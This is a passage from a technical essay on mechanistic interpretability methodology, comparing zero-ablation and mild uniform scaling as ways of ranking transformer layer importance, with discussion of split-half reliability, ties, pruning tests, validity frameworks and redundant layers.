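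If both tests use the same passages, their errors are not independent. A few passages that depend heavily on layer 12 would raise its score in both tests and make the two rankings look more alike than they are. Zhang and colleagues had this problem when they related a model's uncertainty about a question to how much its answers changed. The association was strong when both quantities came from the same trials but fell to 0.21 when they came from separate trials. For layers, the remedy is to correlate the zeroing scores from one half of the passages with the scaling scores from the other half. The ceiling here is simply √(0.95 × 0.60) = 0.75, because all three correlations come from half the data.

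Some rankings are very repeatable. Huang zeroed each head of GPT-2 small on two sets of 100 short word-copying sequences, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.974. But those sequences all had the same form, and ordinary text varies more. The end layers can raise both the ceiling and the agreement, so the experimenter should also calculate the ceiling for the middle layers alone.

Bootstrapping shows how uncertain a result is. The experimenter draws 1,000 passages from the original 1,000 with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all, then recalculates both rankings and their correlation. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the correlations give a rough interval, though these correlations tend to be slightly low because resampling adds noise. The same draws show which parts of a ranking are reliable. If layer 12 outranks layer 19 in only 60% of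 them, the order of those two layers is uncertain.

Méloux and colleagues resampled the inputs 100 times for each of several tasks and models and searched for the important connections each time. On average, only 56% of the connections found in either of two resulting sets appeared in both. They tentatively propose 80% as the minimum for calling a result stable. Their searches covered far more components than a model has layers and mostly used gradient approximations, so a layer ranking may well be more stable.

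A repeatable ranking can still be wrong, because a test can make the same mistake on both halves of the data. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an example in Gemma-3-12B. For open-ended judgments, the search found much the same connections on both halves of the examples, but those connections did not reproduce the model's behaviour.

### Ties, negative scores and saturated accuracy

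Ranking layers by accuracy produces many ties. Accuracy on 100 questions can take only 101 values, and if mild scaling changes the number of correct answers by at most one in either direction, 30 layers must share three scores. Software often lists tied layers by layer number, and if it does so in both rankings, the ties look like agreement. In a plain ReLU chain without biases, where all layers have the same score, this would produce a perfect correlation even though the scores don't distinguish the layers.

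Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, found the same inflation in search rankings when software broke ties by document number. They describe two sounder approaches. The first averages the agreement over every possible order of the tied items and suits comparisons with a reference ranking. The second also corrects for the information lost to ties and suits comparisons where neither ranking is the reference, as with zeroing and scaling. For Kendall's coefficient, the second approach is called τ-b. For Spearman's, researchers usually give tied layers the average of their places and then calculate an ordinary correlation between the two sets of places. For top-k overlap, a tied layer can count in part. If three layers share places 4 to 6 and k is 5, each counts as two-thirds of a member of the top five.

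Negative scores should keep their sign, so that the layers whose removal helps most rank last. Taking absolute values would place a layer with a score of −0.4 above one with a score of 0.1, although the network does better without the first. But many negative scores are close to zero, and their sign may be noise. In January 2026, *When Less is More* reported the effects of removing each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Six removals raised accuracy on 100 GSM8K questions. Removing layer 28 produced the largest gain, from 48% to 59%, but the 95% interval for the change runs from −3 to +25 points.

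Accuracy also stops measuring damage once it reaches its lowest value. In the same experiment, removing either layer 0 or layer 1 reduced accuracy to 0%, so the two layers tied, although removing layer 1 raised perplexity nearly twice as much. Accuracy can also miss damage when it is near 100%, because a model can become much less confident without getting an answer wrong. Huang encountered both situations in GPT-2 small, which scored 0% on simple sums and 99.5% on the copying task. In both cases, the log-probability of the correct answer (the negative of the loss summed over its tokens) could still vary.

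### A comparison to imitate

The best study to use as a template compares a different pair of measures. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) tested the pruning shortcut of dropping the layers that change the direction of their input least. Each layer's score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the vectors that enter and leave it. They compared this score with the change in accuracy when each layer was removed, using ten datasets and three models (Pythia, Mistral and OLMo).

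They left out the first two and last two layers, which were clear outliers and easy to recognize as important, and kept the 28 in between. The correlations were −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. They are negative because a loss of accuracy counts as a negative change, so −1 would mean perfect agreement. Each correlation pools all ten datasets, which mixes differences between layers with differences between tasks. For zeroing and scaling, calculating one correlation per dataset and reporting the range would be cleaner.

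They also compared each layer's place in the two rankings. Cosine similarity put a layer in the wrong place in 93.8% of cases, and substantially wrong in 53.6%. The 93.8% is weaker evidence against cosine similarity than it may seem, because a random order of 28 layers would be wrong 96.4% of the time, and even a useful ranking would often miss by a place or two. The 53.6% is more informative because it excludes small errors.

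Layer 16 of OLMo had a low cosine score, but removing it reduced accuracy by 66% on average. Hinostroza and colleagues prove that a transformer can be built to make this discrepancy arbitrarily large. In their construction, one layer writes a large number into an entry of the vector that has no effect on the answer. The next layer adds a tiny number to the entry that decides the answer, which hardly changes the vector's direction. A third layer then multiplies the tiny number by a huge factor, so removing the second layer makes every answer wrong.

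The construction also shows that zeroing and scaling can disagree about a layer's importance, although the paper does not use it for that. Multiplying the middle layer's contribution by 0.9, or even 0.5, leaves a number that the third layer can still amplify enough to give the right answer. Measured by accuracy, the middle layer therefore has no importance under mild scaling but the greatest possible importance under zeroing.

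Their score corrects for guessing. With A for the intact model's accuracy, A′ for the accuracy without the layer and r for the accuracy of random guessing, it is

1 − max(A′ − r, 0) / (A − r).

On questions with four options, the accuracy from guessing, r, is 25%. If the intact model's accuracy is 80%, a layer whose removal lowers it to 69% scores 1 − 44/55 = 0.2, and one whose removal raises it to 85.5% scores −0.1. All layers whose removal lowers accuracy to 25% or below tie at 1. The formula is meaningless if the intact model does no better than guessing.

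In Llama 3 8B, on four datasets, scores from about 500 examples were close to those from 3,000, and the same layers came out as important. A comparison that includes mild scaling may need more examples, because the differences between layers are likely to be smaller when little has changed. Correlating the scores from one half of the examples with those from the other half would show whether 500 is enough.

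### One ranking per task and measure

The zeroing ranking depends on the task, so a scaling ranking has no single zeroing ranking to match. Song and colleagues removed single layers of Llama-3.1-8B and tested the model on several tasks. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description, removing an early layer lowered accuracy by up to 30 points, while removing a middle or late layer had almost no effect. On GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution, early and middle layers both mattered, and the most damaging removals lowered accuracy by about 60 points. On MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, removing early or middle layers also lowered accuracy, but never by more than 6 points.

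Hinostroza and colleagues found similar contrasts for single layers. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41% on a set of mathematics instructions and by about 1% on a set of programming instructions. Removing layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy by about 25% on the mathematics set and lowered it by about 6% on the programming set.

*When Less is More* gives a full table for Llama-3.1-8B, which allows a comparison of two measures of the same intervention. Ranking the 32 layers by the rise in perplexity and by the fall in GSM8K accuracy gives a ρ of about 0.08. (The article reports −0.083 because it uses the change in accuracy, which is negative when a layer matters.) Both measures put layers 0, 1 and 31 in the top three. Without the first two and last two layers, ρ falls to about −0.23, so the small positive value depended on those four layers. The lower value is still compatible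 with no relationship, since ρ has a standard deviation of 0.19 for random orderings of 28 layers, and the accuracy scores rest on only 100 questions.

Two zeroing rankings of the same model can be unrelated when one uses perplexity on general text and the other uses accuracy on mathematics problems. Repeating the comparison between zeroing and scaling on two or three kinds of text, with the same measure each time, shows how much the choice of text affects the rankings. If the zeroing and scaling rankings agree at 0.5 on the same text, but the zeroing rankings from two kinds of text agree at only 0.4, the choice of text matters more than the choice of intervention.

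### Removing layers in each ranking's order

For pruning, two rankings can be compared by how well the model works after layers are removed in the order each one gives. For each ranking, the experimenter can zero the layer ranked last, then the last two together, then the last three, and so on, and plot the loss at each step. The two curves start at the intact model's loss and meet again when no layers are left. In the eight-layer example, they would already meet after six removals, because both orders have removed layers 2 to 7 by then, so the experimenter has to compare them before that point.

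*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) uses this design for attention heads, but starts with the highest-ranked ones. It zeroes growing sets of heads in the order given by each of five rankings, and in five random orders for comparison. Random orders are useful for layers too. If removing layers in the scaling order does at least as much damage as removing them at random, mild scaling doesn't help with pruning that model.

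This test favours the zeroing ranking because it evaluates both rankings by zeroing layers. On the passages that produced it, the zeroing ranking cannot do worse than the other at the first step, since it starts with the layer whose removal does the least damage. Ranking layers on one half of the passages and removing them on the other half eliminates the advantage of shared noise, but the zeroing ranking still benefits from using the same intervention as the test. The choice of intervention can matter a lot. When Arora and colleagues evaluated rankings of model components, some gradient methods did well when the evaluation replaced components' values with those from another input, but not nearly as well when it set them to zero.

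The advantage becomes smaller after the first step, because removing one layer can change how much the others matter. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed the eight lowest layers in the original ranking from Mistral, its accuracy on the mathematics instructions was 0.22. When they instead removed eight layers one at a time and ranked the rest again after each removal, it was 0.44. The order should stay fixed when comparing the original rankings, but both rankings should be updated after every step when testing which is the better guide for pruning.

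In their main pruning test, they removed a quarter of Llama 3 8B and measured average accuracy on eight benchmarks, which was 70.0% for the intact model. When they chose the layers separately for each benchmark using its own training questions, average accuracy was 67.5% with ranking by lost accuracy, 59.5% with cosine similarity and 54.9% with perplexity. Ranking by lost accuracy had the same kind of advantage that zeroing would have, because accuracy also decided the result. It lost that advantage when they ranked the layers on general web text, and average accuracy was then 50.2%. Cosine similarity stayed at about 60% whatever text it used.

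The remaining layers should not be retrained during the test, because retraining can hide the difference between the rankings. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from their models and then retrained the models. The two methods scored 60.5% and 59.6% on a scale where random guessing is 0, and removing layers at random was also competitive.

A second version of the test favours the scaling ranking instead. The experimenter multiplies the outputs of the lowest-ranked layers by 0.9 rather than zeroing them, again adding one layer to the set at each step. If the same ranking's order does less damage in both versions, that ranking is better even under the intervention used to produce the other. If each ranking's order does less damage only in its own version, neither ranking can replace the other, and someone who plans to delete layers should use the zeroing ranking.

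## What a disagreement says about the measurement

If zero-ablation and uniform scaling rank the layers differently by more than noise can explain, either one of the tests has a fault or the two measure different things. Once the experimenter has found and corrected any faults, the choice between the rankings depends on what the ranking is for.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists have long had the same problem with tests of intelligence and personality. They distinguish a test's reliability, which is how well its results repeat, from its validity, which is whether it measures what its users think it measures. Validity is hardest to establish for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as layer importance. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses this problem for psychological qualities. Ranking the layers separately on two halves of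 the passages tests only reliability.

Mechanistic Validity, a framework for judging claims about groups of components in neural networks, borrows these ideas. Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Theory* takes up two requirements that Campbell and Fiske set in 1959. Different methods should agree about the same quality, and they should agree more strongly than one method does about two different qualities. For layers, this means running both tests on two tasks. Here are two invented outcomes:

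| Rankings compared | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing and scaling, both on mathematics | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Zeroing on mathematics and zeroing on stories | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Zeroing on mathematics and scaling on stories | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The rankings depend mostly on the task in network 1 and mostly on the method in network 2. But this comparison assumes that the two tasks use different layers. If mathematics and stories need the same layers, a correlation of 0.8 between the two zeroing rankings is not a problem, and only the correlation of 0.3 needs explaining.

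Even a high correlation between zeroing and scaling only modestly supports either measure, because both shrink one layer at a time towards zero and so could be wrong in the same way.

Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M6 — Construct Coverage* asks researchers to state the gap between what an instrument nominally measures and what it actually measures. Zero-ablation is nominally a measure of importance, but it actually measures how much the loss rises on certain passages when one layer adds nothing and the others keep their trained weights. Scaling by 0.9 measures how much the loss rises when the layer's weights are a tenth smaller. Both measurements can be correct for the same network even if they rank its layers in opposite orders.

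Few papers are this explicit. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. The papers often offered ablation effects or similar measurements as causal support without stating those assumptions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends that researchers say which quantity they want to estimate and which interventions they allow.

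### Finding the cause

Six causes can make the two rankings differ, and each has its own test:

| Cause | Sign | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal strength | Layers that work mainly through their feed-forward part rank higher under scaling than under zeroing | Multiply every layer's output by the same s and compare again |
| Invariant parameters | Scaling scores are close to zero even for layers whose removal ruins the model | Multiply the parameters by 10 and see whether the loss moves |
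| A threshold in the response curve | A layer scores almost nothing at 0.9 and a great deal at 0 | Sweep s from 1 to 0 and find where the order changes |
| An unnatural zero | Zeroing does far more damage than mean ablation | Use the layer's average output as the reference value in both tests |
| Compensation | Later components change their outputs, and the score is smaller than the layer's direct contribution | Hold later components at their original outputs |
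| A saturated metric | Many layers tie at the lowest possible accuracy or at the intact model's accuracy | Rank by loss |

Ranking by loss is the natural first step, because it needs no new runs if the experimenter saved the losses.

Multiplying a layer's weights by 10 reveals invariance more clearly than shrinking them does. The small constant inside the normalization step matters less as the vectors grow, so an invariant layer stays invariant. In a layer without invariance, the output of a gated feed-forward part grows about a thousandfold, which almost certainly changes the loss noticeably. In a model like Olmo 3, the factor should apply only to each part's last matrix, because scaling the earlier ones affects the gates.

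Holding later components at their original outputs excludes compensation from the measurement, but it can also exclude the layer's indirect effects. Suppose a layer adds 1 to the answer's score directly, later components use its output to add another 3, and a backup component restores 2 when the layer is removed. The ordinary ablation score is 1 + 3 − 2 = 2. Holding every later component fixed gives 1, because the components that use the layer's output still add their 3. Holding only the backup fixed gives 4, which is the layer's full effect without compensation.

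Unequal strength, invariant parameters and a saturated metric are faults in the procedure. Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Validity* points out that a faulty instrument calls for repairing the instrument, not changing the claim. A threshold is a property of the network, and two good tests should give different results when one is present. Whether an unnatural zero or compensation counts as an error depends on the claim. Someone who wants to know what information a layer carries should correct for both, but someone who plans to delete the layer should not, because the deletion will produce both effects too.

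*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) describes a way to find out how much correction a local score needs. In a small transformer, gradients predicted the effects of fairly large changes to several components at once with an R² of 0.818, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Multiplying all the predictions by one fitted constant raised the R² to 0.960, and eight trial interventions were enough to reach 0.948.

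Multiplying every layer's score by the same positive constant doesn't change the ranking, so if zero-ablation and mild scaling rank the layers differently, no single constant can convert one measure into the other. The next step is to try separate constants for groups of layers, such as those dominated by attention and those dominated by feed-forward computation. An experimenter could fit these constants by zeroing eight layers of SmolLM2, then check the predictions on the other 22. If the predictions fail, mild scaling can't replace zero-ablation in that model.

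### Removal as the true measure

The argument for zero-ablation has two premises:

1. A layer's importance is what the network would lose without it.
2. A network with that layer's parameters at zero is the network without it.

If both hold, the rise in loss is the layer's importance, and every other score is at best an estimate of it. Hinostroza and colleagues come close to this position, arguing that the best measure for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers, is the accuracy a model loses when a layer is removed. They were criticizing cosine similarity rather than scaling, but their example shows that a poor substitute can lead to a wrong conclusion about the network. Earlier work had removed layers in order of cosine similarity, and the results suggested that reasoning tasks need all the layers. When Hinostroza and colleagues chose the layers by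 lost accuracy instead, Llama 3 8B kept over 75% accuracy on HellaSwag with 22% of its layers removed.

The objection concerns the second premise. The remaining layers learned their weights with the zeroed layer in place, so the zeroed network differs from one trained without that layer. Shah and colleagues write that "Ablation is not removal", because zeroing pushes the network's activations away from their usual range and leaves the component in the computation.

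This objection is correct, but training without each layer in turn can't rank the layers. All 30 layers of SmolLM2 have the same shape, so training without layer 12 and training without layer 20 would both mean training the same 29-layer network. Apart from random variation, every layer would get the same score. The first position therefore holds in a narrower form. Zero-ablation measures exactly what this trained network loses when one layer stops contributing and nothing else adapts, and calling that quantity "importance" is a choice of definition.

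### Small scaling as the truer measure

Supporters of mild scaling start from a different idea of what a score should describe:

1. A score should describe the layer's work in the network as it normally runs.
2. The network runs normally only while its layers receive vectors like those they received in training.
3. Scaling a layer by 0.9 keeps the vectors close to normal, and zeroing it may not.

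The premises are reasonable, but they do not show that mild scaling measures importance better. A layer can be essential even though most of its output is surplus. If a later layer needs only a fifth of the signal, scaling the output by 0.9 gives a score of zero, which correctly shows that the network can lose a tenth of the signal but not that it can lose the whole layer.

Smaller steps are not always more accurate either. Erramilli derives a bound on the error of a slope that an experimenter estimates from a finite step. For a response curve with curvature c, and with τ for any error in the measured change in loss, a step of size ε = 1 − α gives an error of at most

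½cε + τ/ε.

The first term comes from the bend in the curve, and the second from dividing a fixed error by a small step. With c = 2 and τ = 0.0001, the bound is 0.101 at α = 0.9, 0.02 at α = 0.99, and 0.101 again at α = 0.999. Using the same passages for both runs keeps τ small, because much of the random variation cancels.

### Two quantities, neither of which corrects the other

According to the third position, the tests change the network in different ways, and the effect of one change does not determine the effect of the other. Khemais (2026) gives the most exact version of this argument in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, but for a different pair of interventions, weight ablation and activation patching. Activation patching replaces a component's output on one input (the receiver) with its output on another (the donor).

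Khemais treats a yes-or-no decision as the sign of a sum. If component i has strength cᵢ(x) on input x and affects the decision with weight wᵢ, then

score(x) = rest(x) + Σ wᵢcᵢ(x).

Patching component i changes the receiver's score by wᵢ times the difference between the component's strengths on the two inputs. Ablating it changes the score by −wᵢcᵢ(receiver), where cᵢ(receiver) is its strength on the receiver. The size of one change doesn't limit the size of the other. For example, if a component has strength 5 on both inputs, patching it does nothing, but ablating it changes the score by −5wᵢ.

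The reverse also happens. Take two components with weight 1, no other contributions, and strengths of −0.5 each on the receiver and 1 each on the donor:

| Intervention on the receiver | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | No |
| Patch either component | 0.5 | Yes |
| Ablate either component | −0.5 | No |

Each patch alone flips the decision, although no single ablation does. Khemais found a milder disagreement in a small transformer trained to look up values in a list. Patching the output of its first feed-forward block changed the answer in 85% of cases, but ablating the weights that produce that output still left 57% of the answers correct.

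In this model, multiplying a component's output by s changes the score by −(1 − s)wᵢcᵢ(receiver), which is 1 − s times the change from zeroing it. This factor is the same for every component, so zeroing and scaling rank the components identically. Both measure levels, so the contrast between patching and ablation does not carry over directly to them.

Another of Khemais's results is more useful here because it covers an attention head whose output also feeds the normalization and feed-forward part of its own layer. Removing a vector η from the head's output changes the feed-forward output by an amount proportional to η, plus a remainder of at most Λ‖η‖², where Λ is a limit on the curvature. Scaling the head's output by 0.9 instead of zeroing it removes 0.1η, which reduces the proportional part to a tenth and the limit on the remainder to a hundredth. Zeroing and output scaling can therefore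 disagree only because of such remainders and similar curvature in later layers and in the loss.

These results don't give a cutoff for when a disagreement is serious. Across 39 ablations in five small transformers, the simple sum tended to predict worse when components interacted more (rank correlation −0.83). A clear dividing line in the first 14 ablations disappeared when Khemais added the other 25. In a companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), Khemais tested five instances of the task with Mary and John on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The gap between patching and ablation appeared in most of them and was weak or absent in at least one.

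Stronger evidence for the third position comes from *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), which patched attention heads in two directions. Patching in one direction damages a normal run by inserting a head's output from an altered prompt, and patching in the other repairs a run on the altered prompt by inserting the head's normal output. The two effects differ by an interaction term, which measures how much the head's effect depends on the rest of the network. Rank correlations between the two directions ranged from 0.996, for prompts that differed in one word, to 0.10.

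In GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John, inserting the normal output of one head raised the margin by 2.575, but removing that output lowered it by only 0.294. Four backup heads ranked between 4th and 12th by repair but between 15th and 128th by damage. Nine heads that detect the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 by damage but between 19th and 139th by repair. Each ranking placed some heads low that the other placed high, so neither could be used to correct the other. Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat the difference as information about how the heads work together.

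They also gradually moved six heads' outputs from their normal values to their replacements, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. This weakens the case for small scaling a little further, because interaction may account for about the same share of the effect in a small change as in a full replacement.

The third position is the best supported of the three once procedural faults are fixed. The slope at one end of a response curve and the average slope along it are different quantities, and a network can have any combination of the two. Taken too far, however, this position would excuse any faulty test, since every test measures something. For example, scaling the matrices of an Olmo 3 layer mostly measures a peculiarity of the SiLU function, which is not a useful basis for ranking layers.

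### Two layers, either of which is enough

Redundancy is a hard case for all three positions. Suppose layers P and Q each write the same signal with size 1, and the network answers correctly whenever the total is at least 1. A wrong answer raises the loss by 5. A third layer, R, does a small separate job. Removing R raises the loss by 0.1, and scaling it by 0.9 raises the loss by 0.01.

| Intervention | Total signal | Rise in loss |
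|---|---|---|
| Scale P by 0.9 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Zero P | 1 | 0 |
| Scale P and Q by 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Zero P and Q | 0 | 5 |
| Patch P with a signal of −1 from another input | 0 | 5 |

Zeroing and scaling agree that R matters most and that P and Q don't matter at all. Anyone who used either ranking to choose two layers to remove would pick P and Q, which is the worst possible pair.

The first position implies that neither P nor Q is important, although the network fails when both are removed. Its supporters can reply that importance belongs to sets of layers. By the decomposition that Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove, the joint effect of 5 is the sum of 0 for P, 0 for Q and 5 for their interaction. But a ranking of single layers cannot include the interaction. The second position does worse, because even scaling both layers by 0.9 has no effect. The network's performance suffers only when their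 combined signal falls below half its original size.

The third position handles the case best, because it allows different answers to different questions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists necessity and sufficiency as separate scores. Neither P nor Q is necessary here, and each is sufficient. Zeroing one layer tests necessity, while removing Q first and then measuring P's contribution tests sufficiency and gives 5. Patching P also exposes its influence, as in Khemais's example with two components.

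Single scores can't reliably identify such pairs in a real model. In GPT-2 small, one backup head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the main heads as well. The effects of three other backups hardly changed, even though their single scores looked more like those of redundant heads.

### Choosing a measure for a purpose

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that an explanation of a network can be correct only relative to a purpose, and warns that researchers can exploit this freedom to pick the explanation they prefer. An experimenter should therefore choose the measure of layer importance before seeing the rankings.

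For pruning, the right measure is the damage from removing a layer, because the finished model will run without it. Ranking the remaining layers again after each removal handles simple redundancy, because once P is gone, Q's score rises from 0 to 5, which protects Q from being removed too. If the model will be trained further after pruning, the right measure is its performance after that training.

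Local sensitivity is a suitable measure for small errors in the weights only if the errors resemble the change used to measure it. Models that store their weights in fewer bits often use one scale factor for a whole group of weights. If one factor covered a whole layer, a small error in it would scale the layer uniformly. Rounding errors differ from weight to weight, so they also change the direction of the weights. In a layer directly followed by normalization, uniform scaling has no effect, but rounding can still do damage. Erramilli advises testing a score at the scale where it will be used. For rounding, that means adding errors of the expected kind and size.

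An explanation of a behaviour needs a stated contrast, such as why the model answers "Mary" rather than "John", or why it names an owner rather than a location. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) compares zeroing a sublayer's output with replacing it with the same sublayer's output on another prompt. On factual questions, zeroing ranked the first feed-forward sublayer of GPT-2 small ninth among the model's 24 attention and feed-forward sublayers, while the paper's replacement-based method ranked it first. For the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", inserting that sublayer's output from a prompt about the location of the Cologne Carnival moved "Yahoo" from first to 95th among the model's predictions.

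Guo and colleagues also compared swaps between different kinds of prompts to find out what information the part carries. The swap's measured effect was 0.214 when the two prompts differed in both subject and relation (such as ownership or location). It was 0.172 when they shared a subject but only 0.081 when they shared a relation, so this part mainly carries the relation. The attention part of the tenth layer showed the opposite pattern. Its swap effect fell from 0.067 to 0.014 when the prompts shared a subject and hardly changed when they shared a relation.
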